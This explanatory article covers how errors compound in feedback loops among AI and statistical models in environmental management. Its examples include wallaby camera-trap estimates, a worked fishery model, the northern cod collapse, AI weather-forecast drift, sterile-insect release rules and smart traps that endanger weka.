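# Feedback loops between AI systems in environmental management: how errors compound, and what validation, model diversity and human oversight can do

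## How AI systems in environmental management come to depend on one another

Environmental management covers monitoring ecosystems and intervening in them, through work such as counting wildlife, setting hunting and fishing limits, controlling pests and choosing which land to protect. Much of the monitoring and some of the decisions now rely on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine-learning models, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An agency may run several models in sequence, each using the previous one's output. When the final action changes the landscape, and the landscape supplies the next round of data, this creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its own later input, directly or through the environment. An early mistake can then carry into later data and be taken for evidence.

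### From a photograph to an action and back

Wallabies thrive on King Island, off the north-west coast of Tasmania, where pasture feeds them all year. Their numbers can grow until they damage the native vegetation, and the Australian Government has recommended further control. Planning that control requires a population estimate, and Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, tried to get one from photographs with as little human checking as possible. The photographs came from 36 camera traps (unattended cameras triggered by passing animals) that the state's environment department had set up to monitor deer. The cameras took 216,001 images in five months.

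A classifier then named the animal in each image. A classifier is a model that assigns a label (here one of fifteen, such as deer, possum or "macropod", the family of wallabies and kangaroos) and attaches a confidence score between zero and one. It can go wrong in two directions. A false positive reports the target when it is absent; a false negative misses it when it is present. Counting either kind takes ground truth, the best available direct evidence of what is there, such as an expert-verified record or a field survey. On King Island it came from three people who spent about two weeks checking the first seven weeks of images by eye. Two ratios summarise such a check:

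precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Overall accuracy was 94%, but that figure includes empty frames correctly labelled as empty. When most frames are empty, accuracy can stay high even if many animals go unreported.

Next came the population model. It divides the survey into weeks and takes in, for each camera, only whether the week brought at least one detection. If r is the chance that any one animal turns up on camera in a week, a site with k animals yields a detection with probability

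p = 1 − (1 − r)^k

With r at 0.2, a site with one wallaby gives a detection in 20% of weeks, and a site with five gives one in about 67%. The model finds the numbers of wallabies most likely to have produced the observed pattern of weeks with and without detections. At k = 0 the formula gives p = 0, so in the model a site without wallabies can never yield a detection, and a single false positive forces the estimate there to at least one. A missed wallaby does less harm, provided the camera catches another one the same week. This probably explains why Anschau and colleagues found that identifying empty weeks correctly mattered more to the estimate than catching every week with an animal in it.

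The team then replaced the hand-checked record with raw classifier output, keeping only detections above a set confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the abundance estimate was very close to the hand-checked one. That is encouraging for automation, but nobody had counted wallabies on the ground at the time, so both estimates could be off by the same margin.

The King Island study ends with the wallaby estimate. In a full chain, a planning tool or a manager with a spreadsheet turns the estimate into a recommendation, such as culling a certain number of wallabies or fencing a particular paddock. A ranger or a device carries it out, and the cameras photograph the remaining animals. The same classifier then processes the new images, closing a loop in which only the ranger needs to see the animals directly.

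### Four kinds of dependence

In the simplest kind of dependence, one system uses another's output as its input. The King Island population model's only information about the animals comes from the classifier's detections, so the classifier's errors carry over into the model.

One model's output can also become another's training data. In the British Bat Survey, experts verify bat calls that software has identified, and the verified calls are then used to improve the software (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*). An error in training data lasts longer than an error in the input to a single estimate, because it can affect every label the next version of the model assigns.

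Sometimes one model is used to check another. The King Island classifier averaged the scores of two models, a large and a medium version of the same detector. An animal that only one model detected could not score above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 required both to detect it. Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when they tend to make different errors, but these two were trained on the same pool of annotated photographs.

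Two systems can affect each other without a data link if they work on the same ecosystem. In 2025, drone teams in Tanzania moved more than 150 elephants nearly 70 km, from sisal farms back to Mkomazi National Park, according to Daily Maverick's *How South Africans are using high-tech to rewrite the rules* (2026). Suppose a separate group had been estimating the park's elephant population from camera-trap images that month. Its model would have shown an increase too large to come from births, and a planner who didn't know about the drones might have concluded that the park's herd was thriving. The error would be hard to trace, because an auditor who examined either system alone would find nothing wrong with it.

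### Feedback that corrects and feedback that enlarges

Monitoring is often done to provide feedback. In adaptive management, a standard approach to natural resources, managers act in repeated steps and use the monitored result of each step to revise the next. A thermostat works in the same way, turning the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response counteracts the change that triggered it. A wallaby cull that grows when the population is large and shrinks when it is small is a negative feedback loop, and it can hold the population near its target for years.

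Positive feedback amplifies a change, whether the change is good or bad. For example, a model might direct survey teams to the ponds where it already predicts a rare frog. The teams find frogs there and look nowhere else, so the new records strengthen the prediction and the teams return to the same ponds the next year. The model's confidence in its predictions rises, but its map of where the frog lives is no more accurate.

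Negative loops have a weakness too, because they correct the measured departure from a target, which may differ from the actual one. If the thermostat's thermometer hangs beside the radiator, the loop will keep the rest of the room steadily too cold. Similarly, if a cull relies on a classifier that labels some hares as wallabies, it would hold the real wallaby population below its target, and the stable readings would look like good management.

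### What is in use in 2026, and who acts

Environmental managers commonly use AI for identification and advice. In a policy review without new data, Ammar and colleagues sort the outputs of AI in applied ecology into detections, alerts, trends and lists of priorities, all of which are information for somebody else to act on. They describe a move from after-the-fact analysis to operational use, and research on "agentic" systems, software that plans and carries out steps by itself. The agentic systems they mention automate data analysis rather than land management.

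Daily Maverick reports that a drone census of private reserves near South Africa's Kruger National Park produced nearly three million images, which machine-learning software used to map more than 50 species. In north-east China, footage from a tiger and leopard park reaches monitoring centres within about a minute. In Global Times' *AI helps track tigers, gibbons and elephants to turn sightings into protection*, a manager at the company that supports the system says it identifies species with over 90% accuracy and, for some species, individual animals with over 80%. These are the company's own figures, and researchers still review uncertain matches. According to Financial Express' *Wildlife conservation in the digital age*, a camera system in West Bengal detected 266 elephant events near villages and sent alerts in about 42 seconds on average. People still have to respond to such alerts.

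*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) records specialists' informed expectations and does not measure how widely AI is used. Fourteen biodiversity professionals collected 51 emerging issues, scored them anonymously before and after a day of discussion, and ended with ten. Two of the ten concern AI. The first covers field tools: species suggestions on the citizen-science platform iNaturalist, camera traps that send alerts to a phone, and sound recognition for birds, frogs and insects, which South African researchers are still testing. The second is analysis, and the group thinks AI could soon be the main tool of land-use planners and government regulators. The group calls the field tools error-prone and adds that fewer ecologists now have the field experience to check them.

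*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 journal articles on AI for camera traps and found that 35% reported deployment in the field. Agencies can run a system without publishing anything about it, so this figure reflects researchers' practice more than rangers'.

Fewer systems act automatically, and the clear examples perform narrow tasks. *From pixels to conservation* describes roadside cameras that can switch on a warning for motorists when an animal approaches, and some smart traps spring only when an onboard classifier identifies the target species. Designs for farming go further. *Beyond Algorithmic Accuracy*, a review of AI for controlling insect pests, discusses closed-loop management in which the same sensing system could guide variable-rate spraying, delivery by robot or drone, or the release of a pest's natural enemies. By contrast, rangers pilot the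 drones that herd elephants in Tanzania.

Whether a person or a machine acts matters a good deal for responsibility, but less for whether a feedback loop exists. A ranger who patrols wherever the map directs her closes the loop as surely as a robot would, unless she notices something the map left out and reports it.

### The case for automating

People cannot review camera-trap images as fast as the cameras collect them. A review that Anschau and colleagues cite found a median lag of two to three years in Australia between the end of data collection and publication of the analysis. A wallaby population can boom and crash in that time, so even an estimate based on carefully checked images can be out of date when it is published. Without automated monitoring, images often go unexamined, although critics sometimes compare it with expert review of every photograph.

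Some decisions must also be made within minutes or less. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* gives the examples of polar bears in towns, elephants near railway lines and pumas attacking livestock, where detection must happen within seconds to be useful. Conservationists often have to act before the data are available, because the species could be lost while they wait.

It is harder to establish how much the AI contributes. In one Indian tiger reserve, where an app automatically warns villagers about elephants, reported conflict incidents fell from 445 in 2022–23 to 107 in 2024–25. The account relayed by Financial Express attributes the fall to a combination of monitoring, forest management and enforcement, so the app's share is unknown.

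### Systemic risk and AI agents

Models that each work well may still fail in combination. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, define systemic risks as those that evolve from interactions among people, machines and the environment and can cause disruptions that spread from one part of a system to the next. They draw on the idea of the "normal accident", in which a small disturbance in a tightly connected system grows into a serious failure even though the operators run every component properly. Their example is a regional network of internet-connected farms, where problems can spread to the food supply.

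Two mechanisms in their paper bear directly on linked models. The first, "transfer context bias", arises when someone uses a model built for one setting in another. Several of the South African scan's participants give an example in allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026): a bird-call model trained on city recordings may report pigeons everywhere in a natural area. Any model that relied on its output would then inherit the error. The second mechanism is a trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Optimising land for a single product tends to simplify its ecosystem, which makes it less able to cope with a drought or a new pest. A later paper on farming, *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, adds the risk that uniform planting advice from AI will reduce crop diversity.

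The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the published paper *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability* puts investment in AI for farming, aquaculture and forestry at $8.5 billion between 2007 and 2020. The harms are less certain, and Galaz and colleagues call many of the risks tentative and hard to quantify. The nearest thing to a field case in the paper is perhaps a set of forest and carbon models that were moved from Australia to Indonesia and caused controversy there, apparently in part because of the change of setting. Four years later, *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a report with funding from Google DeepMind, still described transfer bias as something that "could emerge".

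Global environmental change is usually defined as change that humans cause. In *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change*, the ecologist Matthias Rillig (2026) argues that AI agents, software that pursues a goal through many steps with minimal human intervention, would put machine decisions between people and their effects on the environment. He concedes that people remain the ultimate cause because they design and deploy the agents, but he thinks the added distance is enough to treat this kind of agency as a new force. He expects agents to take direct control gradually, starting in places that people already manage tightly, such as farms, plantations and city plantings. An agent that ran weeding, watering and pesticides for maximum profit might give little weight to soil health or pollinators. Agents in trade or traffic could also affect ecosystems indirectly, and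 these effects, like those of many agents interacting, could be wider and harder to foresee. Rillig also sees possible gains, since a well-monitored system could respond faster and use more evidence than managers can now.

This argument is about the future and is not based on data. The journal labels the piece as not peer-reviewed, though it went through two rounds of editors' comments. In his newsletter, Rillig (2026, *AI agency as a new force in global environmental change*) admits that "we have simply no idea what could happen". For 2026, the concern that Galaz and colleagues raise seems more pressing than Rillig's, because a cascade needs only connected systems, which already exist. Rillig's scenario requires managers to hand over control, which they have mostly not done so far.

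There is less evidence about longer chains of AI systems. The evidence for single links is fairly good. It includes records of what field systems detected and how fast, and experiments that compare a classifier with hand-checked images. For two links, there are a few tests like the one on King Island, which passed data through once, without acting on the output or feeding results back. The evidence for whole loops is mostly simulation, expert judgement and analogy. None of these works documents a case in which an error passed from one AI system to another and harmed an ecosystem. That is only mildly reassuring, since finding such a case would take a field survey that relied on neither system.

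## How an error grows, settles or disappears in a loop

An error is often small when it enters a chain of models. For example, a classifier might label a few hares as wallabies, or a forecast might be 5% too high. Whether the error grows, settles or disappears depends on how much of it remains after each pass through the loop and how much new error each pass adds.

### The loop gain

Take the error to be the estimate minus the true number, so an estimate of 5,200 wallabies where 5,000 live has an error of 200. Suppose that a fixed fraction g of the error carries over into the next round and that every round adds the same new error b. Then

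next error = g × present error + b

The fraction g is the loop gain. If the first error is e, the error after one round is ge + b, and after two rounds it is g²e + gb + b. After n rounds it is

g^n × e + b × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1))

When g lies between 0 and 1, g^n shrinks towards zero and the original error disappears. The sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − g), so the error settles at

b / (1 − g)

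If 10 animals of new error are added each year, the total error settles at 20 animals with a gain of 0.5, 100 with a gain of 0.9 and 1,000 with a gain of 0.99. With a gain of 1, old error never fades, so the total grows by 10 every year and reaches 1,000 after a century. With a gain of 1.1, it passes 1,000 in year 26.

A better model mainly lowers b, the error added on each pass through the loop. An independent observation, a measurement whose errors do not come from the model it is used to check, lowers the gain g because it replaces part of the old estimate with data that do not contain the old error. When the gain is below 1, one remedy can partly substitute for the other. For example, at a gain of 0.9, halving b and cutting the gain to 0.8 each halve the lasting error. At a gain of 1 or above, the error keeps growing, and a smaller b only delays that growth.

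Real systems track many quantities, and errors in one spread to the others. The number g then becomes a matrix, and the error stays bounded if all the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches errors in its characteristic directions) are smaller than 1 in magnitude. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) derives the matrix version of b/(1 − g) for a neural network that helps steer a machine. Once the network starts steering, it moves the machine into states that were rare or absent in the network's training data, which produces a lasting offset even when the loop is stable. The result holds only near the machine's normal operating point, and Lippi tested it on a simulated oscillator.

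### Random error, shared bias and delay

So far, b has had the same sign in every round. Random errors add up to less because they partly cancel. At a gain of 1, random errors of about 10 animals per round typically add up to an error of about 100 after a hundred rounds, whereas a constant bias of 10 per round adds up to 1,000.

Averaging reduces independent errors but not an error that every measurement shares. Suppose 100 drone counts of a crocodile population each have an independent random error of about 500, and all are also 250 too high because the detector mistakes some logs for crocodiles. Averaging the counts cuts the random error to 500/√100, or about 50, but leaves the bias at 250. More flights would reduce the random error further, but not the bias. Averaging partly reduces errors that are only partly shared.

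Delay can turn a good correction into a harmful one. For example, suppose a population is 100 animals above its target and would otherwise stay constant. Each year a manager removes the surplus shown in the latest report, but the report is a year old. In the first year the report shows no surplus, so the manager does nothing. In the second year the manager removes 100 animals and the population reaches its target. The third year's report still shows the old surplus, so the manager removes another 100, leaving the population 100 below target. The manager then restocks with the same delay, and the cycle repeats every six years.

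Correcting half of the reported departure each year makes these swings die out. Corrections must be smaller when the information is older. With reports two years old, the swings grow if the manager corrects more than about 62% of each departure. The limit falls to about 45% with reports three years old, which is about how late the published results of Australian camera-trap studies typically arrive.

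### A harvest set by a wrong model

A made-up fishery shows how these effects combine. The water can support 10,000 fish, and the stock starts at 5,000. It follows logistic growth, in which the yearly increase is

r × stock × (1 − stock/10,000)

The true growth rate r is 0.3, so a stock of 5,000 fish, half the carrying capacity, adds 750 in a year. An automated forecaster uses 0.4 and predicts 1,000. It sets the yearly catch at 20% of its estimate of the stock. Under logistic growth, the largest sustainable catch is a share r/2 of a stock held at half capacity, so this rule would give the largest sustainable catch if r were 0.4.

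Suppose first that nobody counts the fish. Each year the forecaster takes its own estimate of 5,000, adds 1,000 for growth and subtracts a catch of 1,000, so the estimate stays at 5,000. The real stock falls to 4,750 after one year, about 3,690 after five and 1,820 after ten. About 600 fish remain at the end of year 12, and the catch takes them all in year 13.

The loop gain explains why the end comes so soon. Subtracting the equation for the real stock from the one for the estimate removes the catch, which is the same in both, and leaves

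gain = 1 + 0.3 × (1 − (estimate + stock)/10,000)

new error = 0.1 × estimate × (1 − estimate/10,000)

With the estimate stuck at 5,000, the new error is 250 fish a year. The gain is exactly 1 at the start and rises to about 1.13 by year 12, because a depleted stock also produces fewer young. If the gain had stayed at 1, the fish would have lasted 20 years.

Blending an accurate yearly count with the forecast, with weight w on the count, multiplies both the gain and the new error by 1 − w. The model's growth rate and the 20% rule both stay wrong.

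| Weight on the count | Stock after 10 years | Stock in the long run | Estimate in the long run | Yearly catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,820 | Gone in year 13 | 5,000 | None |
| 25% | 3,070 | Gone in year 32 | About 1,280 just before the end | None |
| 50% | 3,500 | 2,750 | 2,990 | 600 |
| 100% | 3,760 | 3,330 | 3,330 | 670 |

With equal weights, the gain settles at about 0.564 and the new error at about 105 fish a year. The formula gives 105/(1 − 0.564), or about 240 fish, which is the gap between the estimate and the stock in the table.

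In the 25% row, the gain is below 1, so the error grows more and more slowly. It still exceeds 1,000 fish, and the stock cannot support the resulting catches. In this example, the fishery survives only if the count has a weight of more than a third. A gain below 1 keeps the error bounded, but the bound can still be too large for the stock to survive.

Even a perfect count doesn't correct the harvest rule, because the rule uses the wrong growth rate. With the correct rate, the agency would take 15% of the fish each year, which would keep the stock at 5,000 and the annual catch at 750. Instead it ends up with a third fewer fish and a smaller catch.

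Suppose the agency that makes no counts buys a second AI as a safeguard and trains it on the forecaster's archive. Every record shows an estimate of 5,000, a catch of 1,000 and a following estimate of 5,000, so the only growth rate that fits is 0.4. The second model therefore gives the same estimate as the first, and their average is still 5,000. Two accurate counts would have been more useful than the second model. If they showed a fall from 5,000 to 4,750 after a catch of 1,000, the stock must have grown by 750, which gives a growth rate of 0.3.

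Real counts are noisier than in this example. If each is off by about 10%, a gap of 250 fish in the first year is easy to dismiss as chance, but by year five the gap in the uncounted fishery is about 1,300. Checking single forecasts would also miss the problem, since the first is only about 5% too high. Closed-loop testing makes the flaw obvious by running the forecast, the catch and the next estimate together for several years.

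### Northern cod

In a real fishery, crews would normally notice that they were catching less for each day at sea. Off Newfoundland and Labrador, however, the offshore trawlers' catch rates showed the decline too late. Canada closed the northern cod fishery there, which had been the largest in the world, in 1992 after the stock collapsed. Government scientists assessed the stock with conventional statistics, not AI, but their estimates were part of a similar loop. The stock estimate shaped the catch limit, the limit governed the fishing, and the fishing supplied part of the data for the next estimate.

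The scientists reconstructed past numbers from the ages of the fish that boats had landed. This works well for older generations, whose fish have mostly died or been caught, but gives little information about how many fish are alive now. To estimate the current number, they needed an index, a yearly measurement that rises and falls with the stock. One index was the trawlers' catch for a given amount of fishing effort, taken from logbooks, and the other came from a research vessel's trawl survey.

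To use a catch rate in this way, one usually assumes that it is proportional to the stock:

catch rate = q × stock

Here q, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If half the fish disappear and the rest gather where trawlers can find them, q can double, leaving the catch rate unchanged. Better sonar or more experienced crews can have a similar effect.

*Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) reviews how the government's scientists combined the two indices. The method changed nearly every year. In 1983 the scientists calibrated with catch rates alone. In 1984 they averaged the fishing mortalities calculated separately from catch rates and from the survey, and in 1985 they went back to catch rates alone. They averaged again in 1987, fitted both indices together in 1988 with about seven times as much weight on the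 survey, and returned to averaging in 1989. The last assessment of 1992 used only the survey.

According to the review, trawler catch rates followed the stock reasonably well for most of 1978 to 1988. They then kept rising until 1990 while the stock declined, because trawlers could still make good catches from small, dense concentrations of cod. Catch rates dropped steeply after that, about a year before the closure.

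The survey could also be wrong. Its 1986 result showed a sudden increase that did not appear in the catch rates, and later reconstructions agreed with the catch rates. That result was the main reason the scientists overestimated the population in 1987. They lowered the estimate over the next two years as new data came in. An independent observation protects against errors shared with the model, but it can still be wrong, and a system that relies on it completely will reproduce its errors.

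The 1986 assessment also shows how easily two sources of evidence can lose their independence. An internal working paper argued that the government had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s, and proposed weighting the catch rates from different areas by the survey's estimates for those areas. Murphy and Shelton object that this would mix the survey into the index it was supposed to check, so agreement between the two would mean less. The 1987 assessment used a modified version of the method anyway.

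Similarly, bad weather or a change in gear can raise or lower a single survey's count of every age group in one year, so agreement among the age groups is not independent evidence. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, report that assessment biologists had treated such errors as independent and concluded that the cod had died of natural causes. The generations born in 1986 and 1987 looked strong in the survey when young but largely vanished by age five or six. Shelton and Stansbury (2000), in *Northern cod recruitment before, during and after the collapse*, found that the standard method still could not reconcile the survey and catch data for this last wave of young fish.

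Inshore crews had a different view of the stock. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, found that fishermen reported catch rates falling by 40% in cod traps and 75% in gillnets between 1980 and 1991. The official assessments never used inshore catch rates for calibration, partly because the records were poor and included no measure of effort for the smallest boats. Murphy and Shelton analysed the inshore data and confirmed a decline for gillnets in several bays, but found no consistent decline for traps. The inshore evidence did contain a warning, but it was patchy and hard to distinguish from normal variation between years.

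How much the catch rates contributed to the collapse is still disputed. In the strongest criticism, Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that commercial data had shown the stock tripling between 1978 and 1988 while the surveys showed little change, and that catch rates varied roughly with the square root of the stock. If so, a stock that has fallen to a quarter of its former size still yields half its former catch rate, and a scientist who assumes the two are proportional will estimate twice as many fish as there are. Murphy and Shelton reply that the critics used raw figures, whereas the assessments had adjusted theirs for vessel type, season and area, and that the adjusted figures show no such curve. They worked for the department whose assessments were being criticised, which is a reason to read their defence with some care, but they concede that high catch rates added to the overestimates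 just before the closure.

Later studies disagree in a similar way. According to Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), one of the main causes of the overestimates was that catch rates rose as the stock fell, and the overestimates led to an oversized fleet and excessive catch limits. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, a reanalysis using only survey data, also finds that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock was a significant factor in the collapse. In *Why do fish stocks collapse*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) tested whether a shortage of young fish could explain the collapse of six Canadian cod populations. They detected no shortage, and their method would almost certainly have detected a 20% drop.

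On this evidence, misleading catch rates probably made the last overestimates worse, but the fishery's collapse seems to have had more causes than one bad index. *High cod catches could have been sustained in Eastern Canada for decades* (2021) modelled the stock from 1508 to 2019 and estimated that it could have supported catches of about 200,000 tons a year if Canada had let it rebuild in the 1980s.

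### A measured loop in weather forecasting

The cod scientists could only work out their errors years later. Weather researchers can watch an error grow within a week, because the true weather soon arrives for comparison. Many AI weather models are autoregressive, which means that they predict a short step ahead, take the prediction as the new starting point and repeat. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, studied this loop with Aurora, a model from Microsoft that they adapted to the region around Taiwan. Their equation for the error has the same form as the one at the start of this section:

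error now ≈ (J₁ + J₂) × previous error + new error

The matrix J₁ describes how the atmosphere itself magnifies a small difference, which is the butterfly effect of the title. The matrix J₂ describes how the model's own mistakes change when its input is slightly off. In a chaotic system such as the weather, they usually combine to produce a gain above 1 over several steps.

J₂ matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now meets. Aurora learned from real weather states but has to continue from its own predictions. A simple classifier trained to tell one-step predictions from real weather was right almost every time, even though the predictions looked real to experts, so the input had already drifted after a single step. A statistical distance between predicted and real states rose from 0.007 at 6 hours to 0.085 at 24 hours,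 0.552 at 96 hours and 1.105 at 168 hours (one week).

Forecasting next week is harder than forecasting tomorrow even without a loop, so some of the growth in error does not come from the loop. To separate the two effects, Cai and Lin had the model predict distant times directly, without using its own intermediate predictions as input. The error then grew much more slowly.

After a week, the ordinary step-by-step model was wrong by 3.03 °C on average for air temperature near the ground. Another table in the paper shows the temperature error growing from 0.60 °C at 6 hours to 2.61 °C at a week. These errors seem to be from the improved model, because the table's final temperature, wind and pressure-level figures are identical to those the paper gives for that model elsewhere.

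The remedy adds one round of training. The researchers run the trained model one step forward from a real weather state and save the slightly wrong result. They then train the model to go from that wrong state to the real weather at the following step. The model learns to correct its own typical mistakes, which lowers the part of the gain that comes from J₂. The target has to be the real weather, taken here from a standard reconstruction of past conditions based on observations and physical models, because training the model to match its own later output would not teach it to correct its errors.

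This training reduced the one-week temperature error around Taiwan by 14%, from 3.03 to 2.61 °C, and the drift measure from 1.105 to 0.737. The temperature error also fell from 5.30 to 4.66 °C in North America and from 5.25 to 4.76 °C in Europe. In Europe, however, an older technique that trains on stored states from longer forecasts did better, at 4.57 °C. The training helped little on a second, much less accurate system that the researchers had trained from scratch, where the error fell only from 29.4 to 27.9 °C.

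Errors are also less of a problem in weather forecasting, because the forecast doesn't change the weather and each new forecast starts from an observed state, which removes most of the error that built up in the previous one. In the fishery where the fish aren't counted, predictions do affect the stock, and there is no new count to correct them.

### A control law that tolerates wrong parameters

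A wrong model does not always do harm. The sterile insect technique controls a pest by releasing sterilised males. Wild females that mate with them leave no offspring, and with enough releases the population dies out. In *Global stabilization of a Sterile Insect Technique model by feedback laws*, Agbo Bidi, Almeida and Coron (2023) derived a feedback law, a formula that calculates how many sterile males to release at each moment from the current numbers of young mosquitoes in the water, wild males and sterile males.

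In their model, the share of females that mate with a fertile male is

wild males / (wild males + c × sterile males)

where c is the competitiveness of the sterile males, equal to 1 if females don't discriminate. Without releases, and with the parameter values that the researchers chose, each female leaves about 77 daughters on average. To bring that below one, the rule must keep about 76 sterile males for every wild one. The researchers set it to aim for 220.

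They then tested the rule with wrong parameter values. The formula kept the original values, while the simulated mosquitoes followed others drawn at random from wide ranges. The true hatching rate, for example, could be anywhere from a tenth to five times the assumed value, and sterile males could be only half as competitive. The researchers ran 200 such simulations from random starting populations and report that the rule still drove the mosquitoes towards extinction, provided the parameters had not changed too much.

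The margin between 76 and 220 explains part of this. Feedback explains most of the rest, because the rule uses the real number of mosquitoes at every moment. A wrong hatching rate makes the releases too large or too small, but the next observation shows how many insects are left. The fishery with a full yearly count survived for the same reason.

The tolerance has limits. In the worst combination within the tested ranges, with fast breeding and poorly competing sterile males, about 400 sterile males would be needed in the model for each wild one, well over the rule's target of 220. The 200 simulations may not have included a case that extreme. They varied the mosquitoes' biology but assumed accurate, immediate measurements. The mathematics guarantees some tolerance of small measurement errors, but that guarantee may not cover a trap network that missed half the males or reported them a month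 late. The result comes from theory and simulation, without a field trial.

Field teams would have to use adult traps, egg traps and the recapture of marked insects to estimate the inputs, which is expensive. The researchers therefore also propose a simpler rule that uses only the total number of males, fertile and sterile together, which some newer traps can count automatically. Simulations suggest this rule works too, but the researchers could prove that it does only for a limited set of starting conditions.

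## How a more accurate trap can do more harm: rats, weka and automated control

The rule for releasing sterile mosquitoes acts on one species and depends on counting it at every step, but a kill trap in a forest can affect any animal that fits inside it, and often nobody counts the animals it was not meant for. New Zealand uses such traps against ship rats, stoats and possums, invasive mammals that prey on native birds or their eggs. Some manufacturers now add a camera and a classifier so that the trap springs only for pests. *When does management using artificial intelligence lead to unintended consequences?* (2026), by the ecologist Will Godsoe, the mathematician Claire Postlethwaite and colleagues, models how a "smart" trap of this kind would affect both a pest and a native bird. In the model, a trap that gets better at recognising the pest can wipe out the bird.

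### The smart-trap study

Rats and other predators threaten some populations of the weka, a flightless bird. Removing rats should therefore help weka, but traps are also known to harm them. The study adds the trap's decisions to existing equations for how animal populations change. Its results come from mathematics, not a field trial.

A false negative by the classifier lets a rat go free, and a false positive kills a weka. The trap also has a reset time, a period after each kill in which it cannot catch anything else.

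In a plain-language account of the central result, Godsoe, Postlethwaite and Breurkes (2025) start with a cautious trap that wrongly releases 70% of the rats that enter and wrongly kills 1% of the weka. Compared with no trapping, this leaves far fewer rats and slightly more weka. The designers then improve the trap's detection of rats, but it still wrongly kills 1% of the weka that enter. At first the rats decline further and the weka increase, but with still better detection, both species suddenly go extinct.

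More accurate traps can kill more weka because of a feedback loop between the traps and the rats. While rats are common, many traps are full, and a weka that walks up to a full trap is safe. Better detection reduces the number of rats, which leaves more traps open, so the same 1% error kills more weka. Unlike rats, weka cannot replace heavy losses quickly. The published paper concludes that the weka avoid extinction only if the chance of mistaking one for a rat is extremely low.

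### Where the sudden change comes from

A small model with made-up numbers, built from the same ingredients, shows why the outcome changes so abruptly. A forest can support 1,000 rats and 1,000 weka, and it contains 100 traps. After a kill, a trap is out of action for 29 days, until someone empties it. Each rat visits a trap 20 times a year and each weka 25 times. An open trap kills a visiting rat with probability s and a visiting weka with probability f. The share of the time that a trap is open is then

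open share = 1 / (1 + 0.016 × s × rats)

The number 0.016 is the reset time, 0.08 years, multiplied by the 0.2 visits that each rat pays to each trap in a year. (The formula ignores the few traps that weka fill.) The two populations change each year by

rats: 4 × rats × (1 − rats/1,000) − 20 × s × open share × rats

weka: 0.2 × weka × (1 − weka/1,000) − 0.00018 × rats × weka − 25 × f × open share × weka

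The first term in each line is logistic growth, as in the fishery example. The last term is trapping, and the middle term for the weka is predation by rats. With f at 1% and a forest full of rats at the start, the populations settle at these levels:

| Rats detected (s) | Rats | Weka | Time a trap is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traps | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| 30% | 625 | 125 | 25% |
| 40% | 570 | 220 | 22% |
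| 50% | 500 | 300 | 20% |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | Nearly 100% |

Up to 50% detection, better detection fills the traps faster, which protects the weka a little more. Above about 53%, the traps kill rats faster than the rats can breed. As rat numbers fall, the traps stay open for longer, so each remaining rat is more likely to be killed and the decline speeds up. Once the rats are gone, each trap is open five times as much as it was at 50% detection. Each weka then makes 25 visits a year, each with a 1% risk, so the population loses 25% of its birds a year. It can grow by at most 20% a year, so it shrinks until no birds are left.

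The slow growth of the weka sets the error rate that they can survive. With no rats to fill the traps, the population persists only if

f < maximum yearly growth / visits per bird per year

which is 0.2/25, or 0.8%. If the weka could breed as fast as the rats in this example, they would survive any error rate below 16%. A tester who measured only the classifier would see little difference between 0.7% and 0.9%, although one of these rates would eventually wipe out the weka.

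The harm also takes years to appear. If a manager raises detection from 50% to 60%, rats decline and weka increase slightly for about six years before weka numbers start to fall. A manager who judged the new classifier after two or three years would probably call it a success.

Even the cautious setting of 30% is safe only while rats are plentiful. If something else cuts the rats below about 167, the traps are open often enough to eliminate them, and the weka then die out too. Pest control in New Zealand usually begins with a sharp reduction by poison or traps, then keeps numbers low. A second agency that dropped poison in the same forest could therefore cause a previously tolerable trap network to wipe out the weka, even though the two agencies exchanged no data and the classifier made no more mistakes than before.

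### Rare pests and full traps

An accurate trap also looks worse when pests are rare, for a simpler reason. Suppose a trap network that never fills up detects rats on 95% of their visits and mistakes weka for rats on 1% of theirs. If rats make 1,000 visits and weka make 100, the traps kill on average 950 rats and one weka. If rats make only 10 visits, the traps kill on average 9.5 rats and still one weka. The weka's share of the kills rises from about 0.1% to nearly 10%.

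This is a base-rate effect, meaning the reliability of a positive identification depends on how common the target is. The traps' precision (the share of kills that are correct) falls from 99.9% to about 90%, even though the classifier has not changed. The number of weka killed also stays the same, so the base rate alone cannot explain the extinction in the study. The extinction occurs because the traps are open more of the time and so kill more weka.

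Target animals often appear in only a minority of the photographs taken at traps. *Using Camera Traps and AI to Improve Efficacy and Reduce Bycatch* describes trials at rodent traps in Hawaii that each produced 10,000 to 50,000 photographs, of which only 6–20% showed target animals. *Assessing AI in Conservation*, posted on a trappers' forum, describes a check at Motupohue, a New Zealand site with few predators and many birds. One operator relabelled 2,500 images from 80 traps that had onboard classifiers, and agreed with the classifiers on 67% of them. In the worst errors, the classifier had labelled small birds, nearly always waxeyes, as rodents. The operator expected better results at a site where predators were still common. These figures are for images, not kills, and most of the possum errors involved dead possums lying under the kill bar, so the traps' rate of wrongful kills could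 be quite different.

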